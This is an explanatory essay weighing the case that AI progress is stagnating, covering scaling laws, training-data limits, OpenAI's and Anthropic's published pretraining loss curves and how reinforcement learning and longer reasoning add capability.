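# Is AI Progress Stagnating? The Case for a Plateau and the Limits of Current Models

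## What a plateau in AI progress would mean

People who claim that AI progress is stagnating argue that the abilities of large AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are levelling off or soon will be, because the methods behind recent gains are becoming less effective. Many add that current models can pass hard examinations but cannot produce new theory. The dispute dates from at least 2022. It resurfaced in 2025, when two heavily advertised models, Grok 3 and GPT-5, disappointed some reviewers, and again in November 2026, when a panel of experts convened from Stanford University wrote that the industry's main method was reaching its limits.

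Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that take in text and compute how likely each possible next token is. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model writes a letter, a computer program or a proof by producing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the step.

Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. The model's loss is its average prediction error on text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model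 tries a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the model towards the ones that scored well. This is easiest when a machine can check the result, as with a sum or a program that has to pass tests.

Reinforcement learning made reasoning models possible. These language models, of which OpenAI's o1 from late 2024 was an early example, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, taking in the outcome of each step before the next. All of this uses compute, the field's word for computation. Training compute is used to make the model, while inference compute (also called "test-time compute") is used when the model answers. Reasoning models use a great deal of inference compute. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets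 of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

### Plateau, slowdown and three quantities

A plateau, or stagnation, is a period of a year or more in which capability gains fall to near zero although developers keep trying. In a slowdown, gains continue at a lower rate than before. If the best score on a sound measure had been rising by 15 points a year, a rise of 5 points over the next year would be a slowdown, and no rise would be a plateau. The definition requires that developers keep trying because a company that stops training for safety or financial reasons also stops improving its models, which doesn't show how much further they could have improved.

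People also disagree about what would level off. Brian Basgen, a technology executive at Emerson College, asked in EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) whether language models might be a "plateau technology", one that fails to transform society as many predict. He also suggested that they may be a plateau within a longer period of progress, with later breakthroughs coming from other branches of AI. A technology can fail to transform society while it is still improving, and language models could level off without AI as a whole doing so.

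Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of compute yields a smaller gain, which a developer can offset as long as compute grows fast enough. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks the industry's inputs, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds an equal step of capability, each step takes about 17 months at that rate. If growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, a step would take about 30 months. Progress would then be slower, but it would plateau only if compute stopped growing or stopped adding capability, and no other source of gains replaced it.

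Much of the confusion in the debate comes from mixing up three quantities. Inputs are the compute, data and money that developers use. Capability is what the models can do. Economic effect is how much using the models changes output, profits or wages. Each can stall, or nearly stall, while the others grow.

No major input to AI progress has stalled, but growth in sales of computing power has slowed sharply. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. AI capabilities kept improving during the slowdown. Google's Gemini Deep Think won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points, up from the 28 points that earned an AI system silver the year before, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered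 Artificial Intelligence. The survey's economy chapter describes AI companies' revenue as growing at historically fast rates. Chip sales figures also leave out gains in efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), agentic inference capacity, roughly the volume of agent work that the chips can run, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Economic effects can lag in the same way. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software faults, rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a single year. The size of that jump deserves some caution, because OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had found faulty tests in the benchmark and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. Business use of agents,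 meanwhile, remained in single digits in nearly every department. Quartz cited another figure from the AI Index, a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that AI had added 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Stanford HAI, however, estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Most of the tools are free or close to it, so productivity statistics may capture little of that value.

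Pessimists have in mind a stall in capability. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing AI critic, believes he saw something close to one in Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had said it used 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, reported that Grok 3 made up an earthquake in Montana and could not label the basic parts of a bicycle. These errors show that the model was unreliable, but not that it was no better than Grok 2, and Marcus gave no side-by-side scores. Even if capability had stalled, the economic effect could have kept growing, because most firms had yet to make much use of existing models.

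### The case for a wall

Marcus had been making his argument for three years by then. In March 2022 he published an essay called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Deep learning is the family of methods that includes language models, and the essay criticized scaling, the strategy of building models with ever more data and compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, provided the scientific basis for that strategy. It reported that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as model size, data and compute increase. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

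Marcus raised two objections, which he reprinted in 2025. Loss measures how well a model predicts words, and he argued that predicting words is not the deep comprehension that true AI would require. He also called the scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever" and compared them to Moore's law, a trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed. Either objection could be right even if the other is wrong, since loss could follow the scaling laws for another seven orders of magnitude and still be the wrong measure. Prominent figures in the field, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, publicly ridiculed him.

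By February 2025, Marcus was arguing that "pure scaling" had failed to produce artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability at all kinds of tasks. He cited industry figures who had voiced doubts in late 2024 about the returns on larger training runs. The industry had responded to those doubts by letting models use more compute on each question. Marcus granted that this would help for a while on some kinds of problem, but he thought it would probably fall short. Developers were demonstrating the approach on mathematics and coding, where they can generate verified training data in bulk, which they can't do for open-ended problems in the real world. The new systems also still produced made-up information and were expensive to run. Marcus described the companies as making mild improvements without solving the core problems. This is a weaker claim than saying progress has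 plateaued, and it is harder to refute with rising benchmark scores.

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-5. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport asked in an August 2025 essay, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, whether current AI was about as good as it would get for a while. The essay accompanied an article he wrote for *The New Yorker*. Newport found GPT-5 "just fine", somewhat better than earlier models for certain uses and worse for others. More than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring back an older model, GPT-4o.

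In Newport's explanation, the leaps made by GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from larger pretraining runs on more text. Some time after GPT-4, companies that kept enlarging their models saw smaller gains, and from around autumn 2024 they turned to post-training. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Post-training raised scores on particular benchmarks, but he saw no more of the broad leaps in practical ability that people had come to expect. He quoted Marcus, who said few companies were telling him that the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 models.

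Newport's account of diminishing returns inside AI companies bears directly on whether progress is stagnating, though his essay gave no measurements of them. The petition he cited for an older model is weaker evidence because it reflects users' preferences, which may have little to do with capability. His conclusion was milder than his title, since he expected incrementally better products, useful for programming, search and working with large bodies of text. He ruled out only the large leaps that the industry's chief executives had been promising.

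The most recent statement of the case, *AI Goes Mainstream*, has more institutional backing. Published on 10 November 2026, it is the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford has hosted since 2014. AI100 convenes a panel every five years to answer the same questions about the state of the field. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired this panel of 12, whose members include Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) names three more members, all based in Germany: Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan.

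The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that it is now running into constraints. In Constantin's summary, new high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel separately warns about investment that does not yet cover its costs. For the coming years, its members look to better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer before they answer.

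The panel does not forecast a plateau. The constraints it describes concern inputs and one method of using them, and its members expect other methods to take over. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists 12 takeaways, the last of which is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five, if the current pace is sustained. The panel also has reason to be wary of its own foresight. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), one of the announced topics of Wooldridge's presentation of the findings at Stanford was why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. The same institute had published the AI Index earlier in the year, and OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) relays one of its headline findings, that "AI capability is accelerating, not plateauing". The panel's view can be reconciled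 with that finding, because a method can run short of inputs while capability speeds up.

### Five premises

Marcus, Newport and the AI100 panel each hold only part of the pessimistic case. The strongest version combines their points with those of other critics. It rests on five premises, and one can state in advance what would count against each.

1. Returns to pretraining run out. Larger pretraining runs would count against this if their loss kept falling about as far as the fitted curves predict, and if the resulting models were clearly more capable before any post-training.

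2. Post-training does not replace those returns. The contrary evidence would be gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that match the earlier pace and persist from one generation of models to the next. Since Marcus's complaint is that such gains stay within mathematics and coding, they would also have to appear on tasks that no machine can mark.

3. Four shortcomings are structural: low autonomy, slow learning from new experience, weak planning and poor error correction. "Structural" means that more training of the present kind will not remove them. A shortcoming that shrinks steadily across successive models of the same basic design is not structural in this sense, even if a good deal of it remains.

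4. Examination scores mislead. There is certainly room for doubt here. In the survey that records the olympiad gold, Stanford HAI reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, against 90.1 per cent for humans. The premise would lose its force if scores reliably predicted how models do on fresh problems and in real work, research included.

5. Models produce no new theory. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim of this form: a result that experts accept as both new and correct, and whose decisive idea came from the model. The difficulty lies in the word "theory". A proof of an old conjecture is new knowledge, but a critic may hold out for a new concept or framework, and needs to say so before the proof arrives.

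If the first two premises were both true and no other source of gains turned up, AI progress would plateau. Structural shortcomings would affect how capable models would be at that point, and whether they could do a job or only assist with one. The premise about examinations is needed to defend the others, because without it every rise in a benchmark score would be evidence against them. Only the premise about new theory is separate from the question of a plateau, since models could improve for another decade without producing a theory, or produce one next month and improve no further.

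## Pretraining and diminishing returns to scale

Every formula that developers have used since 2020 to plan their training runs includes diminishing returns to pretraining. Critics of scaling make the stronger claim that these returns have become too small to sustain progress. For years, outsiders could judge this claim only from leaks and the reception of new products, because the leading companies rarely published their models' losses. OpenAI published such figures in November 2026.

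### The scaling law and a worked example

The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as the model and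 the text grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from their experiments that E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, a is 0.34 and b is 0.28.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. At that scale, the penalty for size is 0.083 and the penalty for text is 0.163, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with ten times the compute can make both the model and the training text about 3.2 times larger.

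| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

With the 2022 constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29 per cent of the remaining loss above the floor of 1.69. Since less remains each time, the loss falls by 0.07 with the first tenfold increase, 0.05 with the second and 0.04 with the third.

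The last column uses corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024) by Tamay Besiroglu and three co-authors. They reconstructed the original data from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published constants fitted it badly. The published margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500. The new fit puts E at 1.82, A at 482, B at 2,085, a at 0.35 and b at 0.37. This makes the outlook for scaling somewhat worse, because the floor is higher and the 70-billion-parameter model is already closer to it. With the new constants, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12.

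In both versions, the curve keeps flattening but loss continues to fall as long as compute grows, so the pace of improvement depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If yearly growth in compute fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold, a tenfold increase would take five years and eight months instead of 17 months. With the original constants, loss would fall by about 0.015 in the first year instead of 0.053. A decade of 1.5-fold growth would multiply compute by 58, which fivefold growth achieves in two and a half years. That would be a severe slowdown, but whether anyone would experience it as a plateau depends on the practical value of a 0.015 fall in loss.

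### Why small falls in loss can matter

In his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out how poor the returns to scale look. According to OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Under Hoffmann's formula, halving a loss of 1.94 is impossible, because no amount of compute can bring it below 1.69. The paradox is that people who tried each larger model still found it strikingly better than the one before.

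Part of the answer is that loss is averaged over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on working out the next step of an argument, and that a new model gives the correct token a probability of 50 per cent where the old one gave it 1 per cent. This is an important improvement, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.004. Small differences also accumulate over a long passage. A fall of 0.07 per token, the gain from the first tenfold increase in the table, makes a model about a thousand times more likely to reproduce a given 100-token passage exactly.

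The same effect appears in tasks with many steps. If a task needs 100 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes the task about 13 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the final result would conclude that the model had suddenly acquired an ability. In experiments with small open models, performance on some tasks stays at the level of random guessing until pretraining loss drops below a certain value. Strict marking exaggerates the jump in some of these cases, because giving no credit for nearly correct answers hides gradual improvement.

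This partly answers Marcus's objection that loss measures only how well a model predicts words. Developers can forecast a large model's loss from small training runs, but they have no comparable formula for predicting which abilities will appear at a given loss. Small falls in loss have brought new abilities in the past, which suggests, but does not guarantee, that the next fall will too.

### The supply of human text

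The formula also assumes that a developer can always find more text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how much is available. The first version, from 2022, projected that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 version revised this, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved to be good training material and partly because models can learn from the same text several times. The new estimate was about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends at the time continued, developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

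At 20 tokens per parameter, as in the worked example, the whole stock of text would be enough to train a model of 15 trillion parameters. With Hoffmann's original constants, its predicted loss would be about 1.74. An even larger model trained on the same text could lower that by only about 0.01, so the text would run out roughly where the curve is already nearly flat. Training the 15-trillion-parameter model would take some 46,000 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter example.

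At least one leading developer, Anthropic, seems to be far from that point. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures from the company. That is at most 170 times the compute in the worked example. At the same ratio of text to parameters, a model trained with that much compute would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6 per cent of the estimated stock. The true number may be several times higher, because developers often train a smaller model on extra text to make it cheaper to run. High-quality text on difficult subjects is also much scarcer than text in general.

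Developers can add to the stock of training text with synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models. A strong model can expand a bare textbook answer into a full explanation or produce thousands of solved exercises, and developers can discard the wrong results where a machine can check them. Anthropic reportedly used this method in 2024. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the company trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but did not release it, and used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's output.

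The main argument against relying on synthetic data comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and rare features of the original text disappeared over the generations. The problem is milder when developers add checked synthetic text to human text. But this method works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check, and Marcus expected the gains to be limited to those subjects.

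### Orion and GPT-4.5

The belief that pretraining had reached its limits spread widely in November 2024. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that the release of Claude 3.5 Opus had been delayed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company that spring, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His opinion carried weight because he had been one of the strongest advocates of scaling. At a conference the following month, he compared training text to fossil fuel, a finite resource, and predicted that pretraining in its existing form would end.

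SemiAnalysis disagreed, according to Understanding AI, maintaining that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and was held back for commercial reasons. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus model and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a company can transfer most of a large model's abilities to a small one, it has little reason to sell the large one. Outsiders could not tell which account was right, because either disappointing results or a sensible pricing decision would have kept the biggest models off the market.

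OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he believed OpenAI had judged the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

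Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the absence of much larger models to a shortage of chips and to developers' choices. Another hundredfold step would have required about 10^27 operations. By You's estimate, this would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Developers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, above all reasoning models, whose arrival coincided with what Epoch AI identifies as an acceleration in capabilities. The article concluded that growth in pretraining compute had paused and would resume, and it reported that Epoch AI researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. This made the dispute testable, because if Sutskever was right, the loss of later models should have stayed roughly the same.

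### Thirteen models from OpenAI

OpenAI published the losses of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wanted to persuade developers to adopt common limits based partly on this measure. The company had tested each model, before post-training, on a fixed sample of code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the figures are lower than those in Hoffmann's paper and not directly comparable with them.

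The article gives "log-perplexity", another name for loss. Converting it to perplexity requires knowing the base of the logarithm. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the natural logarithm, the usual choice in the field. With that base, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, had a perplexity of 2.5. A model with a loss of about 0.76, which Pachocki credits with groundbreaking results in mathematics, had a perplexity of 2.1.

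In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and was lower still in an unreleased internal model. Most of the fall between GPT-4 and that internal model took place in 2026.

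METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measured the change. Its *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The exact ratio depends on the method, and METR now puts it at between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article that a Swedish editor reviewed.

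A single line for the years before 2026 overstates the progress made in most of them. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by about 0.08. IT之家 reports a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and 0.902 for o3, a later reasoning model. Over the roughly two years from GPT-4 to o3, the loss of OpenAI's main models fell by about 0.01.

The pessimists were therefore right that pretraining, at least at OpenAI, was no longer advancing as before. The company's own records confirm Newport's account of a turn from pretraining to post-training. Mowshowitz reads them the same way and attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

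The evidence is much weaker for the explanation that pretraining had reached a limit. Loss fell by more in 2026 than in the previous three years together, which could not have happened if the method had been exhausted. GPT-4.5 was earlier evidence against this explanation. It was the one model of the flat period for which OpenAI had greatly enlarged the pretraining run, and its loss was 0.876, clearly below that of GPT-4o. It was also more capable. IT之家 gives scores of 137 for GPT-4.5 and 127 for GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. But o3 scored 149 with hardly any improvement in loss over GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was a disappointment mainly because a different method had achieved more, probably at a lower cost.

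The flat line also represents fewer separate attempts at pretraining than it seems to. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, as one would expect if OpenAI had applied different post-training to much the same pretrained model. Products built on the same pretrained model will have about the same loss even if nobody has tried and failed to build a better one. A stall counts as a plateau only if developers keep trying to improve pretraining, and for much of this period OpenAI seems to have put its main effort elsewhere.

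Anthropic's figures support this interpretation. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who also led the 2020 scaling paper, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR's researchers found that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies use different test data, so the curves don't show whose models predict text better. But a limit inherent in pretraining should have stopped both companies' progress at about the same time.

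The curves don't show whether loss has fallen as far as the scaling laws predict, because checking that would require each model's training compute, and OpenAI's chart gives only dates. Raschka, who takes the figures as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, says he would still like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Loss may have fallen over time because of larger training runs or because better methods got more from the same compute. There is some evidence for better methods. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* claims a more than tenfold gain in efficiency for the company's own training method, a figure in which Magic has an obvious interest. It also estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as the earlier Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark 3.3 times. If better methods account for much of the fall in loss, returns to raw scale may be as poor as Ord described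 while returns to pretraining as a whole remain good.

### Doubts about the measurement

The test sample is narrow, consisting only of one company's program code, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits it is small. A small sample could obscure a difference of 0.01, such as the one between GPT-4 and o3, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of about 0.15, because every model was tested on the same text. The choice of code is a more serious concern. If OpenAI put a larger share of code into the training data for its newest models, they would do better on this sample without improving as much on other kinds of text. Pachocki concedes a similar point in a footnote, saying that the ability to predict code is a poor guide to the general capabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. He chose the internal codebase because it is the measure OpenAI relies on most.

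Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause another difficulty. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer covers the same text with 3 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries slightly more information and is harder to predict. A loss of 0.91 would then rise to about 0.94 even though the model predicts the text exactly as well as before. An uncorrected switch could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. Tokenizers could explain the fast fall of 2026 only if a further change had the opposite effect.

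Ord has raised the broader worry that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz considers this possible but doubts it. Such errors do occur. When Magic measured the losses of other companies' open models, it found faults in some of the software for running them and had an outside firm confirm the results. It also prepared its test documents with different software from its training data, because a model can learn a program's quirks and score better for that reason alone. OpenAI's figures have had no outside check. However, Anthropic's curve comes from different models and data, which makes it less likely that the whole acceleration is an error.

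Some part of the loss on OpenAI's code will remain however good the models become, like E in Hoffmann's formula, and Pachocki says that nobody knows how large this floor is. If it were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.3, the same fall would have removed only a quarter, leaving much more room for improvement. Pachocki expects progress in loss to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. That may be true, but it makes future curves hard to interpret. When loss flattens again, pessimists will conclude that progress has stalled, OpenAI can say that the models are nearing perfection on this test, and only a separate measure of capability could settle the disagreement.

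So far, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has shown a change of trend at the time when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, according to Techkoll's account of a research note that METR published on 5 December. The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that the shares of OpenAI's progress that came from this ability and from lower loss have changed over the years. If this is right, longer reasoning raised the indexes before 2026 while loss stayed flat, and a steep fall in loss has since replaced those gains, so total progress has continued at about the same speed. METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

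Others doubt that loss is a good guide to useful ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind who point out that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. OpenAI's best evidence is the model at 0.76. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that the important results began when it switched to that model. Since those models had also gone through post-training, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from pretraining alone.

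### What caused the fall in 2026

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automating its own work. Pachocki adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. METR's separate assessment of Anthropic, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, attributes a much larger share of that company's speed-up to AI assistance.

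In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) uses public information to fill in OpenAI's explanation. According to this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. Once it had solved its pretraining problems, the company could apply two years of accumulated improvements at once, with much more computing power than before. It then had time for another large run before GPT-6.2. The writer does not claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

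If this account is correct, the 2026 rate partly reflects a backlog that a company can release only once, so the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future. Loss fell by about 0.23 from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year. That is well under half of METR's rate for 2026 but nearly three times its rate for the years before.

Pachocki expects progress to accelerate further rather than return to its average rate. He thinks that as soon as 2027 AI systems could produce a rapid succession of advances in pretraining, as he says they have in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. The difference between the two views should soon be visible. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in less than six months at METR's rate for 2026, in a little over a year at the average rate, and in more than three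 years at the rate of the flat years.

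## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as a second source of gains

OpenAI's models became much more capable between GPT-4o and o3, although their pretraining loss hardly changed. Most of that gain probably came from reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made possible. If these methods are also nearly exhausted, the second premise of the pessimistic case holds, and further progress depends on pretraining again.

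### How models learn from checkable tasks

The training starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used about 53,000 mathematics problems for most of its experiments. In its standard set-up, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems at every step. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. In the simplest version of the method, the program then gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each incorrect answer a reward of 0.

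The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in correct answers more probable and those in wrong answers less probable. The reward doesn't show which steps in a correct answer mattered, so the algorithm strengthens all of them, including useless ones. Over many thousands of answers, useless steps appear about as often in wrong answers as in correct ones, so the adjustments to them largely cancel out. Helpful habits, such as checking a result, appear more often in correct answers and grow stronger.

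If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, each answer's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 answers has less than a 2 per cent chance of containing a correct one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a formal proof that algorithms of this kind make no progress if the starting model cannot produce a correct answer. This is the main theoretical reason for thinking that pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

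### Trading inference compute for accuracy

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can put more computation into a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps and using them as it continues. Its answers are more often correct when it tries a second approach or rechecks the arithmetic, so reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers tends to make its reasoning longer, even without a reward for length.

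Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of longer reasoning in a November 2025 preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. At the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning for about 30 times as long, which Sonnet 3.6 could not do productively.

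A model's accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the length of its reasoning. On the AIME, a mathematics contest for American secondary-school students, Ord finds that 100 times the inference compute raised o1's score from about 20 to about 80 per cent. He sees a similar slope for several other models and benchmarks, though some level off earlier. At that rate, each doubling of the reasoning adds about 9 percentage points, so going from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens helps no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000 but takes 50 times as many extra tokens.

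### The dispute over new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches a model anything it could not already do. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt has a chance 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in k attempts.

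Consider a benchmark with only two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the easier problem in 30 per cent of its attempts and the harder one in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the easier one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the harder one. The average scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
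| 128 | 96% | 50% |

On a single attempt, the trained model does almost three times as well. With eight attempts, the untrained model has already overtaken it.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better on one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On a benchmark called Minerva, the largest starting model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the score on one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the score on 256 attempts fell.

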